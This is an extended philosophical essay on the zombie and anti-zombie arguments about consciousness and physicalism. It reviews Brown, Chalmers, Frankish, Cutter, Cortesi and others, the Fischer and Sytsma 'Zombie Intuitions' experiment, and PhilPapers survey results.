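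A commenter on *The Conceivability of Shombies*, under the name Manolo, offers a reason to trust the impression about zombies more. He argues that we need to find only one zombie world to establish that zombies are possible, but must rule out all zombie worlds to establish that anti-zombies are possible. Similarly, it is easier to find one white crow than to find out that all crows are black. Piccinini replies that the two claims are equally strong because each implies that the other is false. But this is also true of the claims about crows, and one of those is still easier to establish. Brown's better answer is that we need to conceive of only one world and can then infer the rest. Manolo's reason therefore has force only if T contains a hidden claim about other worlds.

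The same method can test Frankish's conditions. Suppose philosophers had tried many times to describe in detail how a physical process could be an experience, and every description had turned out incoherent. This would be some evidence that anti-zombies are inconceivable, just as centuries of failure were some evidence that nobody could square the circle. It would not refute physicalism, so it would meet condition (b). It would meet condition (a) only if the philosophers had found a fault in the descriptions other than being able to imagine the process without the experience.

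If this record were twice as likely when anti-zombies are inconceivable, our credence in zombies would rise from 0.47 to about 0.64. Without the impression that zombies are coherent, it would be about 0.61. The zombie argument would then not be redundant, but it would add very little to the other evidence, because in this example zombies are almost as likely to seem coherent when they are not as when they are.

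The example has so far assumed that CP is true, but the two impressions are also evidence about CP. Suppose that CP has a 0.5 chance of being true, and that if it is false, zombies and anti-zombies are both ideally conceivable. The chance that both seem coherent is then 0.81 if CP is false and, on average, 0.675 if it is true, so when both do seem coherent, our credence in CP should fall to about 0.45. If our impressions were much more reliable, so that incoherent scenarios seemed coherent only one time in ten, it should fall to 0.1. The clash between zombies and anti-zombies is therefore strong evidence against CP only if we are good at telling what is coherent; otherwise, it makes more sense to doubt our impressions.

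### Brown's case for deprioritizing

Brown is willing to grant the inference from conceivability to possibility, and he wrote *The Conceivability of Shombies* partly to correct the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which had listed him among those who reject it. He objects instead that defenders of the zombie argument move without justification from "zombies seem conceivable to me" to "zombies are ideally conceivable". Anti-zombies seem conceivable to him, but if he announced that they were ideally conceivable, his opponents would accuse him of begging the question.

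Brown thinks people's impressions follow from theories they already accept, perhaps without realising it. In the 3:AM interview he suggests how this might mislead someone about zombies. According to higher-order theories of consciousness, which he takes seriously, a mental state is conscious when the person is aware of being in it. Someone who tries to imagine a zombie may instead be imagining a creature that is physically very similar to us but lacks this awareness. Such a creature would have no experience, but it would not be a physical duplicate of us, so its possibility would be compatible with physicalism. A dualist can explain Brown's impression in the same way, by saying that he is imagining a duplicate whose brain is connected to non-physical experiences by laws he has failed to exclude.

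If the theories people already accept produce their impressions, the two impressions in the numerical example are not independent. And if a person's theory would produce the same impressions whether or not it was true, those impressions are no evidence of which scenario is coherent. Brown applies this to himself. To the extent that he accepts Chalmers's framework, he finds anti-zombies conceivable and zombies inconceivable, but he thinks we learn more from such judgments about our presuppositions than about consciousness.

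Brown advises us to "deprioritize" a priori arguments about physicalism, whichever side they favour. As he explains in *The Problem of Zombie Minds*, he takes the idea from policing, where something can remain a legitimate concern without being a high priority. A perfect reasoner might be able to tell a priori whether consciousness is physical, but we will have to find out by studying the brain and testing theories of consciousness. Brown compares this with water. Even if someone could in principle deduce that water is H2O from more basic facts, chemists discovered it by experiment, and a priori arguments played no part. Once we know from science which theory is true, we will also know whether zombies or anti-zombies are really conceivable, but we will no longer need the argument. This approach depends on whether science can decide between physicalism and dualism, and Balog thinks both might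 fit all the scientific findings.

Chalmers can object that we have more to go on than impressions. He points out that imperfect reasoners know some things about ideal conceivability, such as that 0 = 1 is not ideally conceivable. He also argues from structure and change that zombies are conceivable. Brown is right that this argument has not persuaded everyone, and that physicalists and dualists disagree about its premises. But disagreement alone does not establish his claim that we have no a priori reasons that could decide the matter. To establish it, he would have to find a fault in Chalmers's argument, or an equally good argument for anti-zombies.

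Brown thinks the zombie argument may be sound, but that we are in no position to know that it is. Unlike Frankish, he therefore does not need to say that CP is false or that the argument is unsound. He guesses that physicalism is true and that zombies will stop seeming conceivable as we learn more, so Cortesi describes him as leaning towards type-C physicalism.

Brown returned to anti-zombies in *Consciousness as representing one's mind* (2025), a book about higher-order theories. According to Cortesi, he says there that the strength of the anti-zombie argument is that it grants dualists as many of their assumptions as possible, and that physicalists can accept that consciousness is real without accepting that it is non-physical. Cortesi finds the same type-C leaning in the book as in Brown's 2010 paper. In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Dualism*, Brown had said that his aims did not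 much depend on whether he accepted Chalmers's framework, but Cortesi reports that in the book Brown explicitly endorses the framework's account of meaning, with its primary and secondary intensions. This makes it harder for him to dismiss an objection to anti-zombies that starts from that account.

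## How well anyone can judge what is ideally conceivable

In *The Conceivability of Shombies*, Brown accuses defenders of the zombie argument of begging the question when they move from finding zombies coherent to claiming that even perfect reasoning would find no contradiction in them.

Saying "zombies seem conceivable to me" does not beg the question, because a physicalist can accept it as an honest report. But the report does not prove what people infer from it, and as evidence it is only as good as our ability to notice incoherence. A dualist begs the question only if they trust the impression about zombies and dismiss the matching impression about anti-zombies solely on the grounds that dualism is true.

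Chalmers accepts that impressions of conceivability can mislead. In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, he discusses Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Someone who knows no proof either way can find both the conjecture and its denial conceivable, though only one of them is possible. Chalmers concludes that there is no reason to think both are ideally conceivable. Nobody would treat the apparent coherence of the denial as a reason to think the conjecture false. Similarly, if CP is true and physical terms have a single intension, zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be ideally conceivable, even if both seem conceivable.

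In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers found it obvious that zombies are conceivable, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he recognised that he could not rely on this intuition, so he gave five arguments. One is the story of the tiny people who take over a brain's work. Others appeal to physical duplicates who see colours differently, to Mary, and to the apparent impossibility of learning about experience from physical information alone. These four may persuade someone with no opinion about zombies, but anyone who distrusts the intuition that zombies are conceivable can distrust the intuitions behind these arguments for the same reason. Kirk, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, admits there that his own arguments from the 1970s had this weakness. Chalmers's remaining argument is that nobody has an analysis of consciousness that would let physical facts imply it, and this depends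 on his claim that physics describes only structure.

### Bailey's objection

The philosopher Andrew Bailey thinks arguments from ideal conceivability are useless to us. We are not perfect reasoners, so we cannot know what a perfect reasoner could not rule out.

Chalmers replies that we clearly know some things about what is ideally conceivable. We know that "0 = 1" is not ideally conceivable and that "someone exists" is. We also know that no reasoner, however good, could establish a priori that there is a table in this room.

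These examples refute Bailey's general claim, but the ways we know them don't help us judge whether zombies are ideally conceivable. We know that "0 = 1" is not ideally conceivable because we can see the contradiction, and better reasoning would not remove it. To know that zombies are ideally conceivable, we would have to know that no amount of reasoning would reveal a contradiction. We know that "someone exists" is ideally conceivable because it is true, and correct reasoning never rules out a truth. But if we are conscious, "P is true and Q is false" is false of our world. The table example relies on our having seen rooms without tables, but nobody has knowingly observed a zombie.

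Physicalists cannot easily use these methods for anti-zombies either. If physicalism is true, we are anti-zombies, so anti-zombies are ideally conceivable. But a physicalist would have to know that physicalism is true before using this fact.

We can sometimes know that a false hypothesis is coherent. For about two thousand years, mathematicians tried to derive Euclid's axiom about parallel lines from his other axioms. Their failure suggested that one could deny the axiom without contradiction, but did not prove it. In the nineteenth century, they found structures within ordinary geometry that satisfy the other axioms and violate this one. Any contradiction in the new geometry would therefore also be a contradiction in ordinary geometry, whose consistency nobody doubted.

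A similar demonstration for zombies would describe, in terms that everyone accepts as coherent, a situation that makes P true and Q false. Chalmers thinks that imagining the absence of consciousness is no harder than imagining a world without angels. But nothing in an ordinary description of a world implies that it contains angels, so we can imagine their absence just by leaving them out. P may imply that there is experience, as Chappell thinks it implies that there are tables. If it does, leaving experience out is not enough.

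Another difficulty is that nobody can state P. Daniel Stoljar argues that we probably lack some of the relevant physical facts and therefore cannot properly conceive of a world that contains all of them but no experience. Chalmers replies that new discoveries in physics would probably describe more structure. If the missing facts concern the intrinsic nature of matter instead, he regards Stoljar's position as a version of Russellian monism, which his conclusion already allows for.

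So Chalmers is right that imperfect reasoners can know what is ideally conceivable, but his claim to know that zombies are ideally conceivable depends almost entirely on the argument about structure. The impression that zombies are coherent is weak evidence by itself, and he hardly needs it if that argument is sound.

### An experiment with two words

The word "zombie" may itself influence people's impressions. Fischer and Sytsma tested this in *Zombie Intuitions* (*Cognition*, 2021) on people with little or no training in philosophy.

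To most people, a zombie is a film monster with a rotting body and no inner life. Over 80 per cent of the uses of the word in a random sample of American English had this sense. Readers of philosophy have to drop the rotting body but keep the missing inner life. Fischer and Sytsma think people cannot fully suppress one part of a familiar stereotype while using another. If they are right, the word "zombie" inclines readers to think a creature is not conscious, even when the rest of the description would lead them to think it is. Fischer and Sytsma call this effect linguistic salience bias.

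The researchers could not simply ask people whether zombies are conceivable. In an earlier study, they had asked participants whether a description of an unconscious duplicate was conceivable and whether it was contradictory. If participants understood both words, those who found the description more contradictory should have been less likely to call it conceivable, but the answers showed no such pattern. About a quarter of the participants gave the same answer to both questions, for example that the description was both conceivable and contradictory.

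The main experiment used Chalmers's test for positive conceivability, in which a person imagines a situation, supposes it is actual, and considers what follows. Participants read about future scientists who copy a person molecule by molecule. The copy has a body and brain just like the original's and behaves the same way, but "all is dark inside". The text called the copy a "zombie" for half the participants and a "duplicate" for the other half. Participants then rated statements about the copy on a seven-point scale.

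Fischer and Sytsma recruited participants by advertising a free personality test on Google. Of the 638 who met the entry conditions, 247 passed the checks on attention and comprehension. For the final count, the researchers kept only the 188 who agreed that the copy had the same brain as the original and denied that it behaved differently. The table gives the percentage who disagreed with each statement about consciousness:

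| Statement about the copy | "Zombie" (93 people) | "Duplicate" (95 people) |
|---|---|---|
| It could have conscious experiences | 32.3% | 20.0% |
| It would have an inner life with feelings and emotions | 39.8% | 20.0% |
| It would be sentient and experience its surroundings | 31.2% | 15.8% |
| There is something it would feel like to be it | 31.2% | 22.1% |

Fischer and Sytsma conclude that the bias accounts for up to half of the apparent conceivability of zombies. They also conclude that most of their participants could not positively conceive of zombies, since only 15 to 20 per cent thought the "duplicate" lacked consciousness.

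The effect of the word is fairly clear for the second and third statements. The difference for the fourth could easily be due to chance. For the first, the reported p-value of 0.04 fits a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The zombie argument does not need the word "zombie". Chalmers (2022) replies in *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)* that philosophers used other labels for years, such as "imitation man", and their arguments seemed no less effective. Chalmers also thinks that Fischer and Sytsma's experiment asked the wrong questions, because neither was about whether an unconscious duplicate is conceivable. Asking whether a "zombie" would be conscious is like asking whether an unconscious duplicate would be conscious, and the answer is no by definition. Asking whether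 a "duplicate" would be conscious is asking what would happen if someone made one, and Chalmers would answer yes, because he thinks the laws of nature would make it conscious.

Fischer and Sytsma meant the phrase "all is dark inside" to tell participants in their experiment to imagine a copy of a person without consciousness. Liu (2022), in *All is Dark Inside*, doubts that participants understood it. Chalmers uses the phrase only after saying that zombies have no conscious experience, but the experiment gave no such explanation. "Dark" can also mean sinister or pessimistic, and Fischer and Sytsma themselves found that some people took the phrase to mean "full of bad thoughts and feelings". Participants who misunderstood or ignored it would naturally assume that a perfect copy of a person was conscious. Liu suggests saying instead that, as far as the copy's mind is concerned, the lights are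 on but nobody is home.

Fischer and Sytsma had chosen a metaphor because participants who read that the copy was not conscious might repeat this without considering whether it fitted the rest of the story. They also cite a study by Anthony Peressini, who asked undergraduates in plain language whether someone physically and behaviourally identical to them could have no inner experience. Only 12 per cent thought this possible. But as Liu points out, the students may have been thinking about what the laws of nature allow rather than about metaphysical possibility.

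Frankish welcomes the result about the word "zombie" but suspects that "duplicate" also biases people, because it may lead them to imagine a copy that shares more than the original's physical properties. To conceive of a zombie, they have to set aside any laws of nature that would make the copy conscious, as they would to imagine a duplicate of cyanide that is not poisonous. Researchers could test for this bias by telling participants to imagine that only the physical properties are copied.

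The low figures for "duplicate" are therefore poor evidence that people cannot conceive of zombies. The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Fischer & Sytsma's "Zombie Intuitions"* includes these criticisms, a commentary by Edouard Machery, and a reply from Fischer and Sytsma.

Frankish adds that even a perfectly designed experiment would show only how people think of consciousness, and their conception might be wrong. Chalmers can answer that his argument needs only the premise that we have the kind of experience that zombies lack. Most people find this premise undeniable, but Frankish does not believe that anyone has that kind of experience.

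### What philosophers think

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020 and found no consensus on whether zombies are conceivable or possible. In 2009, 16 per cent of the 931 respondents said that zombies were inconceivable, 36 per cent that they were conceivable but not metaphysically possible, and 23 per cent that they were possible. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the 2020 figures as 16, 37 and 24 per cent of the 1,610 philosophers who answered the question. In both surveys, the rest gave other answers. PhilPapers warns against comparing the two sets directly, because the second survey covered a wider group and treated skipped questions differently.

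In 2020, about four-fifths of the philosophers who chose one of these three answers thought that zombies were conceivable. If they all meant the same thing by "conceivable", either that majority or the remaining fifth must be wrong, so training in philosophy does not guarantee a correct judgment. Kirk has argued at different times that zombies are conceivable and that they are not, so he must have been wrong at one of those times.

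But respondents may not all have meant the same thing, because the question did not distinguish prima facie from ideal conceivability. A type-C physicalist, who thinks zombies are only prima facie conceivable, could reasonably have chosen either "inconceivable" or "conceivable but not metaphysically possible".

A large majority can be strong evidence if its members judge independently and are each more likely than not to be right. Philosophers asked about zombies have often read the same articles and discussed the same examples, so their judgments are far from independent. Their answers may also follow from their other views, as Brown suspects. In 2020, 52 per cent of respondents favoured physicalism, and 53 per cent said that zombies were either inconceivable or impossible. These totals do not show that the same people gave both answers, but one would expect this pattern if philosophers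 judged zombies partly by their theories of mind.

Fischer and Sytsma found no sign that the minority of participants in their experiment who thought the "duplicate" unconscious were better placed to judge than the majority, so they conclude that the majority's verdict should outweigh the minority's. The same reasoning applied to professional philosophers would favour the conceivability of zombies. Fischer and Sytsma reply that the word "zombie" probably biases philosophers too, and cite an unpublished study in which philosophers showed framing effects of the kind their theory predicts. But their experiment excluded people with more than minimal training in philosophy, so it cannot show how strongly the word affects someone who has used it in the technical sense for years.

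Philosophers may still be better at this than untrained people, because they have spent longer looking for contradictions. In mathematics, we can learn how far to trust experts' judgments that a hypothesis is coherent, because we can eventually check many of them against proofs. Nobody can check judgments about zombies this way, because there are no agreed past cases in which philosophers judged correctly or incorrectly whether physical facts imply an experience. The survey also had no question about anti-zombies, so it doesn't show whether philosophers find them less conceivable than zombies.

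## How dualists try to break the tie

A dualist who accepts CP and argues from zombies must hold that anti-zombies are inconceivable. To meet Frankish's two conditions, the dualist's reasons for this must neither depend on the conceivability of zombies nor refute physicalism by themselves.

In *Inconceivable physicalism*, VandenHombergh (2017) uses the necessity of identity to prove a similar point about the claim that a certain searing pain is a certain pattern of nerve firing. If the zombie argument is sound and each term has a single intension, that identity is inconceivable.

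VandenHombergh thinks this makes the argument pointless for both sides. Physicalists could hardly take seriously an argument that requires them to find their own view inconceivable, and dualists would have no reason to argue against an inconceivable view. But people can believe things that are not ideally conceivable. Some mathematicians hoped to square the circle, and they learned something when a colleague proved it impossible. The question is whether dualists have anything comparable.

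### Structure and dynamics

Chalmers thinks that nobody could deduce Q from P because physics describes only structure and dynamics. In a passage that Cutter (2023) quotes in *The Inconceivability Argument*, Chalmers says that microphysics locates particles, fields and waves in space and time and assigns them properties such as mass and charge. Physicists define these properties by abstract spaces, such as a continuous range of numbers, and by the effects that one state has on others. A microphysical description therefore covers spatial, causal and mathematical relations (structure) and how they change over time (dynamics).

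Cutter argues step by step that no such description implies experience. First, we seem able to conceive of any arrangement of things in space without experience. This still seems true when we add how the arrangement changes, what causes what, or the mathematical structure of the states. Cutter thinks these steps substantially support the claim, but he allows that there might be structural facts about the brain that nobody has thought of and that do imply experience.

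The same steps can be applied to a thermostat. No arrangement of its parts at one moment implies that it controls a room's temperature. Nor does a record of how the parts move and how the room warms up, since the two could match by coincidence. But adding the causal facts does imply that it controls the temperature. So the first few steps tell us little about the later ones, and the case depends on the claim that causal facts never imply experience. Functionalists deny this claim, so Chalmers has to argue separately that they are wrong about what "conscious" means.

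Even if he is right about that, it does not follow that anti-zombies are inconceivable. If the concepts of physics have no a priori connection with our concepts of experience, someone may be unable to deduce either Q or its denial from P and T. Zombies and anti-zombies would then both be negatively conceivable.

A dualist can answer by appealing to T. If P does not guarantee experience, then P and T together exclude it, just as they exclude angels. But the argument about structure shows only that Q does not follow from P a priori. To conclude that P does not guarantee Q, the dualist has to add CP, which turns this back into the zombie argument.

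The argument about structure does not refute physicalism by itself, since type-B physicalists agree that nobody could deduce Q from P. It is also not independent of the claim that zombies are conceivable, because "Q does not follow a priori from P" just means that zombies are negatively conceivable. This might not matter if the argument gave us a much better reason to think that zombies are coherent than that anti-zombies are. But the less our concepts of physics and experience have to do with each other, the harder it is to see how combining them could produce a contradiction. Anyone who has not already accepted CP can therefore take the argument to support the coherence of both scenarios, and so to count against CP.

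### Imagining experience as a physical process

Dualists could also appeal to how hard it is to imagine that consciousness is a physical process, but Chalmers wants neither side to use what it can or cannot imagine as a premise. That rules out a reply that could help him. The difficulty of imagining anti-zombies does not depend on zombies, and it does not refute physicalism by itself, since something might be true even if nobody could imagine it. If even a perfect reasoner could not imagine anti-zombies, that would meet both of Frankish's conditions and defeat any anti-zombie argument that relied on CP+.

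Frankish rejects the truce. If dualists may use the premise that zombies are conceivable, he sees no reason why physicalists can't use the matching premise about anti-zombies. Chalmers could reply that he argues for the conceivability of zombies rather than merely reporting what he can imagine. But the argument about structure supports negative conceivability. When he uses CP+, he also needs the premise that someone could coherently imagine a zombie, so he would be allowing himself a premise about imagination while denying physicalists one.

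Frankish also offers an explanation of why people resist the idea that experience is physical. We use our concepts of experiences when we attend to our own minds, often with sensory images, and these concepts do not represent experiences as physical. We might therefore find it hard to think of an experience as a brain state even if it were one. If so, the difficulty is weak evidence that anti-zombies are incoherent.

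### What Sepetyi thinks we add to a physical copy

Sepetyi tries to find the contradiction in the idea of an anti-zombie. We begin with a purely physical copy of a human being, with all of that person's physical properties and no others. So far we have conceived only of things like atoms, their arrangement and their movements, and nothing subjective. Then we attribute experiences to the copy. Sepetyi finds it very plausible that this adds something, so that the copy is no longer purely physical. If so, an anti-zombie would have to be purely physical and also have something non-physical.

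A physicalist will say that we have added nothing, just as saying that a glass full of H2O molecules contains water only describes the same contents again. Sepetyi answers that experience is different, because physical truths do not entail truths about experience. He thinks dualists can meet their burden of proof with a reasonable analysis that makes a contradiction plausible, though he does not claim to have proved one. He thinks physicalists cannot offer a similar analysis of zombies.

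He then presents physicalists with a dilemma. If they accept that physical truths do not entail truths about experience, they should accept his analysis and admit that anti-zombies are probably incoherent. If they reject this, they are already denying that zombies are conceivable and do not need the anti-zombie argument.

A type-B physicalist can accept the lack of entailment and reject the analysis. On this view, two concepts can apply to the same thing even though no amount of reasoning would connect them, so a physical description can cover an experience without mentioning it. Sepetyi excludes this by treating metaphysical necessity as a matter of a priori entailment, which amounts to accepting CP. He says Frankish does not challenge this assumption, but Frankish offers the anti-zombie argument mainly as a reason to reject CP.

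The dilemma also overlooks people who have not decided whether physical truths entail truths about experience. They may find both zombies and anti-zombies coherent on reflection, and the conflict between the two gives them a reason to trust the zombie argument less. Sepetyi's analysis of Frankish's conditions is also not independent of the claim that zombies are conceivable, since he says himself that denying his premise amounts to denying that claim.

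### Cutter's argument from inconceivability

Cutter is a dualist who has never found the zombie argument entirely convincing. He relies on the kind of premise that Chalmers was unwilling to use:

1. It is inconceivable that Q holds wholly in virtue of any collection of physical truths.
2. If this is inconceivable, then it is false.
3. If Q does not hold wholly in virtue of any collection of physical truths, then physicalism is false.
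4. Therefore, physicalism is false.

One truth holds wholly in virtue of others if it consists in nothing more than their being true. For example, a party might exist wholly in virtue of some teenagers drinking, dancing and listening to music. Cutter calls something inconceivable if even a perfect reasoner with all the relevant concepts could not positively conceive of it. He counts only truths about structure and dynamics as physical, so his argument does not affect Russellian monism.

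To defend premise 1, Cutter first argues that we cannot conceive of just anything holding in virtue of anything else. Perhaps we can conceive of a bearded man causing a traffic jam by saying "abra kadabra", but we cannot conceive of the jam consisting in his saying it. We also cannot conceive of a lump of matter being bright pink wholly in virtue of being spherical. Cutter thinks it is just as clear that the lump could not have a vivid experience of pink wholly in virtue of being spherical. A better mind could not conceive of this either, because the case is simple and we already have the concepts it involves.

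Cutter then argues that if an experience of pink cannot consist in being spherical, it seems that it cannot consist in any other spatial arrangement. Adding change, causes and mathematical structure does not seem to help, so he concludes that an experience of pink could not conceivably consist in any truths about structure and dynamics. These steps parallel the ones about zombies, and the thermostat is again a reason for caution, because its causal relations make it a device that controls temperature even though its shape alone does not. Cutter admits that his reasoning falls well short of establishing premise 1 conclusively.

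Brown could object that he asks us to conceive of an identity, and that nothing holds in virtue of itself. But Cutter could give a similar argument about identities, since it is no easier to conceive that being pink is the same thing as being spherical.

Premise 2 would follow if every truth were conceivable. Cutter finds this plausible, but he cannot rule out that some fundamental properties are beyond the understanding of any possible mind. He therefore relies on two weaker principles:

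- **Physical Intelligibility:** Every physical truth is conceivable.
- **Ground Intelligibility:** Suppose that A and B are each conceivable, and conceivable together. If B holds wholly in virtue of A, then it is conceivable that B holds wholly in virtue of A.

The first principle implies that physical truths are conceivable, and nobody doubts that experiences are too. So the second principle implies that if experiences consisted in physical truths, it would be conceivable that they did. Cutter knows of no plausible exceptions to the second principle outside the debate about consciousness, and he thinks making an exception for experience alone would be special pleading.

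He adds an argument for those who already accept CP. Suppose that B holds wholly in virtue of A. Either this is conceivable, or it is conceivable that A is true and B does not hold in virtue of A. If the second were conceivable, CP would imply that it is possible. But most philosophers who write about this relation think that if B holds in virtue of A, it does so in every world where A is true. So it must be conceivable that B holds wholly in virtue of A, as Ground Intelligibility says.

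Cutter thinks his argument is better than the zombie argument because it does not need CP, which he has reasons to doubt. Many philosophers believe, for instance, that if Confucius exists, there must also be a set containing only him. Yet we can conceive of a world that contains Confucius and no sets. The logical and set-theoretic terms used to describe this world seem to have a single intension, so CP wrongly implies that it is possible. Philosophers who deny that there are sets face the same problem if they think sets are impossible, because sets are conceivable too. One can save CP by saying that it is a contingent matter whether sets exist, or that they exist by definition, but Cutter would prefer an argument that does not depend on such controversial claims. The example shows at most that some conceivable things are impossible, which gives us no reason to think that anything inconceivable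 is true.

### Does Cutter escape the symmetry?

To reverse Cutter's argument, a physicalist would have to say that it is inconceivable for experience to be anything over and above the physical. Few physicalists believe this. Most think that dualism is false but could have been true, and many admit they can imagine it. Physicalists therefore have no equally plausible version of the argument.

If someone can positively conceive of an anti-zombie whose consciousness depends on structure alone, premise 1 is false. Frankish says that to do this we need only combine the idea of a bare physical duplicate with the idea of consciousness. Cutter sets a higher standard. He thinks we must be able to recognise the imagined situation as one in which consciousness does depend on structure alone. We can imagine a pink ball and say that it is pink wholly in virtue of being round, but saying so does not make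 the idea coherent. The same is true if we imagine a brain and a pain and say that the pain is nothing extra. Frankish's sketch of how our concepts might refer to brain states is a better answer, but he admits he cannot be sure the details are coherent.

The two sides now disagree about a single premise, and physicalists can reject it without their own argument against dualism. The premise also depends heavily on what people cannot imagine, and Cutter himself recommends humility about such questions.

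Cutter's steps about spheres and causes meet Frankish's condition of independence because they do not mention zombies. His whole argument fails the other condition, because it refutes physicalism by itself if it is sound. VandenHombergh (2018), in *Consciousness, Conceivability, and Intrinsic Reduction*, cites Campbell and colleagues for a similar complaint about any argument that physicalism is inconceivable. Cutter can agree with this complaint, since he does not want to rescue the zombie argument and dualism does not depend on it.

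### Ghosts

In *Ghosts and Sparse Properties*, Goff argues that ghosts are a bigger threat to physicalism than zombies are. A ghost is a creature whose whole nature is to be conscious. Descartes's method of doubt suggests a way to conceive of one, which is to suppose that your body and the rest of the world are an illusion and that only you and your experiences exist.

In *A priori physicalism, lonely ghosts and cartesian doubt*, Goff (2011) argues that if we can conceive of ghosts, creatures with no body and no surroundings, we should reject any physicalism that defines experiences by their causes and effects. If "pain" just meant a state that injuries cause and that makes people cry out, it would be hard to make sense of a ghost in pain. Declan Smithies questioned this in an online discussion of Goff's *The Cartesian Argument Against Physicalism* (2012). He pointed out that, according to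 David Lewis, a creature is in pain if it has a state that plays the role of pain in some appropriate population, even if the state doesn't play that role in the creature itself.

Physicalists can allow that ghosts, or immaterial minds, exist in other possible worlds, and our physics could still guarantee our experiences. But ghosts are a problem for Brown, whose argument implies that the painful quality of a toothache is identical to a physical property in every world. A ghost with a toothache would have that quality but no physical properties. So if ghosts can feel pain, Brown's anti-zombies are impossible.

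This argument meets both of Frankish's conditions. Imagining a mind without a body is different from imagining a body without a mind, and physicalists who do not identify experiences with physical properties could accept the result. But those physicalists can still appeal to their own anti-zombies, whose physical states are enough for experience without being identical to it. The argument is also easy to reverse, because someone who finds Brown's identity conceivable can use CP to infer that ghosts are inconceivable.

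In *Laying Ghosts to Rest*, O'Conaill (2021) accepts that ghosts are conceivable but doubts that this shows whether they are possible. He thinks we can conceive of them only because we can stipulate certain things about the situation we have in mind, and that this makes conceivability a less reliable guide to possibility. He does not think this undermines Goff's argument against a priori physicalists, who hold that a perfect reasoner could deduce every truth from the physical ones.

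### Cortesi on whether pain reveals its own nature

Cortesi asks whether physicalists can accept the assumptions that they borrow from Chalmers when they argue from anti-zombies. His four versions of the zombie argument differ in what they assume about our terms:

| Version | Terms for experiences | Physical terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One intension | One intension |
| 2 | One intension | Two intensions |
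| 3 | Two intensions | One intension |
| 4 | Two intensions | Two intensions |

His objection mainly concerns versions 1 and 2, which he thinks Chalmers prefers. If a term has a single intension, Cortesi argues, then anyone who understands it can grasp the essence of what it refers to:

1. Someone who understands a term can work out its primary intension a priori.
2. Its secondary intension depends on the features that its referent could not possibly lack, which are the referent's essential features.
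3. So if the two intensions coincide, someone who understands the term can work out the essential features of its referent a priori.

When we think of an experience in terms of how it feels, we can therefore grasp what it essentially is. Cortesi follows Martine Nida-Rümelin in calling this thesis phenomenal essentialism. He also assumes what he calls weak grounding, the claim that things derived from a more basic level are nothing over and above that level. He finds this assumption in Chalmers, who wrote in 1996 that facts about large objects merely redescribe the microphysical facts.

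Cortesi then argues that the two theses conflict with physicalism if zombies are inconceivable:

1. Suppose that anti-zombies are ideally conceivable. Given CP, zombies are not.
2. So a perfect reasoner could deduce every truth about experience from P and T.
3. So each experience is nothing more than a physical entity or a combination of physical entities.
4. By phenomenal essentialism, the essence of an experience consists entirely in how it feels.
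5. So the essence of some physical entities, or combinations of them, consists entirely in how they feel.
6. By weak grounding, these are nothing over and above fundamental physical entities, so some of the fundamental entities, or combinations of them, are essentially experiential.
7. Physicalists deny this.

Step 1 works in version 1 but not in version 2, because CP allows both zombies and anti-zombies to be conceivable if physical terms have two intensions. Cortesi can still use the rest of the argument against type-A and type-C physicalists, because they already think zombies are inconceivable.

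### Objections to Cortesi's argument

A physicalist might reply that we can grasp the nature of pain in two equally good ways, as a feeling and as a physical state. Cortesi answers that someone who thinks zombies are inconceivable cannot give this reply. Such a person believes a perfect reasoner could get from physical concepts to concepts of experience. Cortesi thinks this is possible only if the two kinds of concept present things in recognisably similar ways, so the concepts of a completed physics would have to present the world as something like a feeling.

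Cortesi defends this requirement only by its intuitive appeal, and it seems too strict. A circle's equation looks nothing like a drawing of the circle, but someone who understands coordinates can deduce one from the other. He could reply that both describe structure, whereas a feeling does not. He would then be relying on the argument about structure and dynamics.

Another weak point is the word "entirely" in step 4. If the way pain feels reveals only part of its essence, the rest could be physical. Cutter, also a dualist, thinks our concepts of experiences reveal part of their nature, but an argument by Adam Pautz has convinced him that they do not reveal all of it.

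Cortesi replies that we can apply the argument to the way an experience appears, even if there is more to the experience as a whole. He thinks an appearance is nothing but an appearance. If its essence were something else, we could distinguish the appearance from how it appears, and so on without end. He adds that it is very hard to believe that someone in excruciating pain might not be having a real experience of pain.

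A physicalist can accept that whatever hurts is pain. The question is what hurting consists in, and we can be certain we are in pain without knowing the answer. The regress also does not have to start. On a higher-order theory of consciousness, an experience appears to us in a certain way because we have a thought or some other representation of our own mental state. That representation could be a physical state whose nature does not appear to us.

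Cortesi says he has not refuted physicalism or shown it to be incoherent. He leaves open whether type-B physicalists can accept phenomenal essentialism, since they allow that zombies are conceivable. He also leaves open non-reductive physicalism, which rejects weak grounding and holds that experiences depend on physical things but are distinct from them. In his final summary he seems to go further, arguing from phenomenal essentialism to the falsity of reductive physicalism without assuming that zombies are inconceivable. If that argument is correct, it also counts against type-B physicalists who think experiences are nothing over and above the physical.

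Phenomenal essentialism is not about zombies, so it meets the independence condition. The longer argument also leaves some physicalists unrefuted, as Frankish's other condition requires. But this helps the zombie argument less than it might seem. If CP is true and physical terms have a single intension, exactly one of zombies and anti-zombies is ideally conceivable. An argument that excludes anti-zombies, combined with CP, therefore establishes that zombies are conceivable and that dualism is true. Dualists would still need CP, but it would no longer matter whether zombies seemed coherent to anyone.

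### The transparency thesis

Phenomenal essentialism resembles what Frankish calls the transparency thesis, the thesis that if two concepts refer directly to the same thing, we can know a priori that they do. He used this thesis in his example of an argument that would make the zombie argument redundant, but he doubts the thesis. Our concept of pain might refer to whichever brain state regularly causes us to apply it, or to the state that it evolved to indicate. In either case, we could not know a priori that this concept and a concept from neuroscience refer to the same state, because we cannot discover causal and historical facts by reasoning alone.

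The transparency thesis compares two concepts, whereas phenomenal essentialism concerns what we can learn about a thing from a single concept of it. Frankish's doubt applies to both. If our concept of pain refers to a brain state because of a causal connection, we can have the concept while knowing very little about the state. Crispin Wright argues in *Counter Conceivability Again* (2018) that we can infer what is possible from what we can conceive only if our concepts are adequate to the essential nature of what we are thinking about. Physicalists deny that a concept of pain based on how it feels is adequate in this way.

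Frankish can give this answer because he is willing to reject CP. This answer is less useful to Brown, who grants CP for the sake of argument and now accepts Chalmers's account of meaning. If two terms each have a single intension and refer to the same thing, CP implies that a perfect reasoner could know this. Brown has already accepted this consequence for "unpleasantness". To answer Cortesi, he would have to deny that a term with a single intension reveals the essence of what it refers to. He could say that our concept of unpleasantness lets us recognise unpleasant states, but that only further reasoning could tell us what their unpleasantness consists in.

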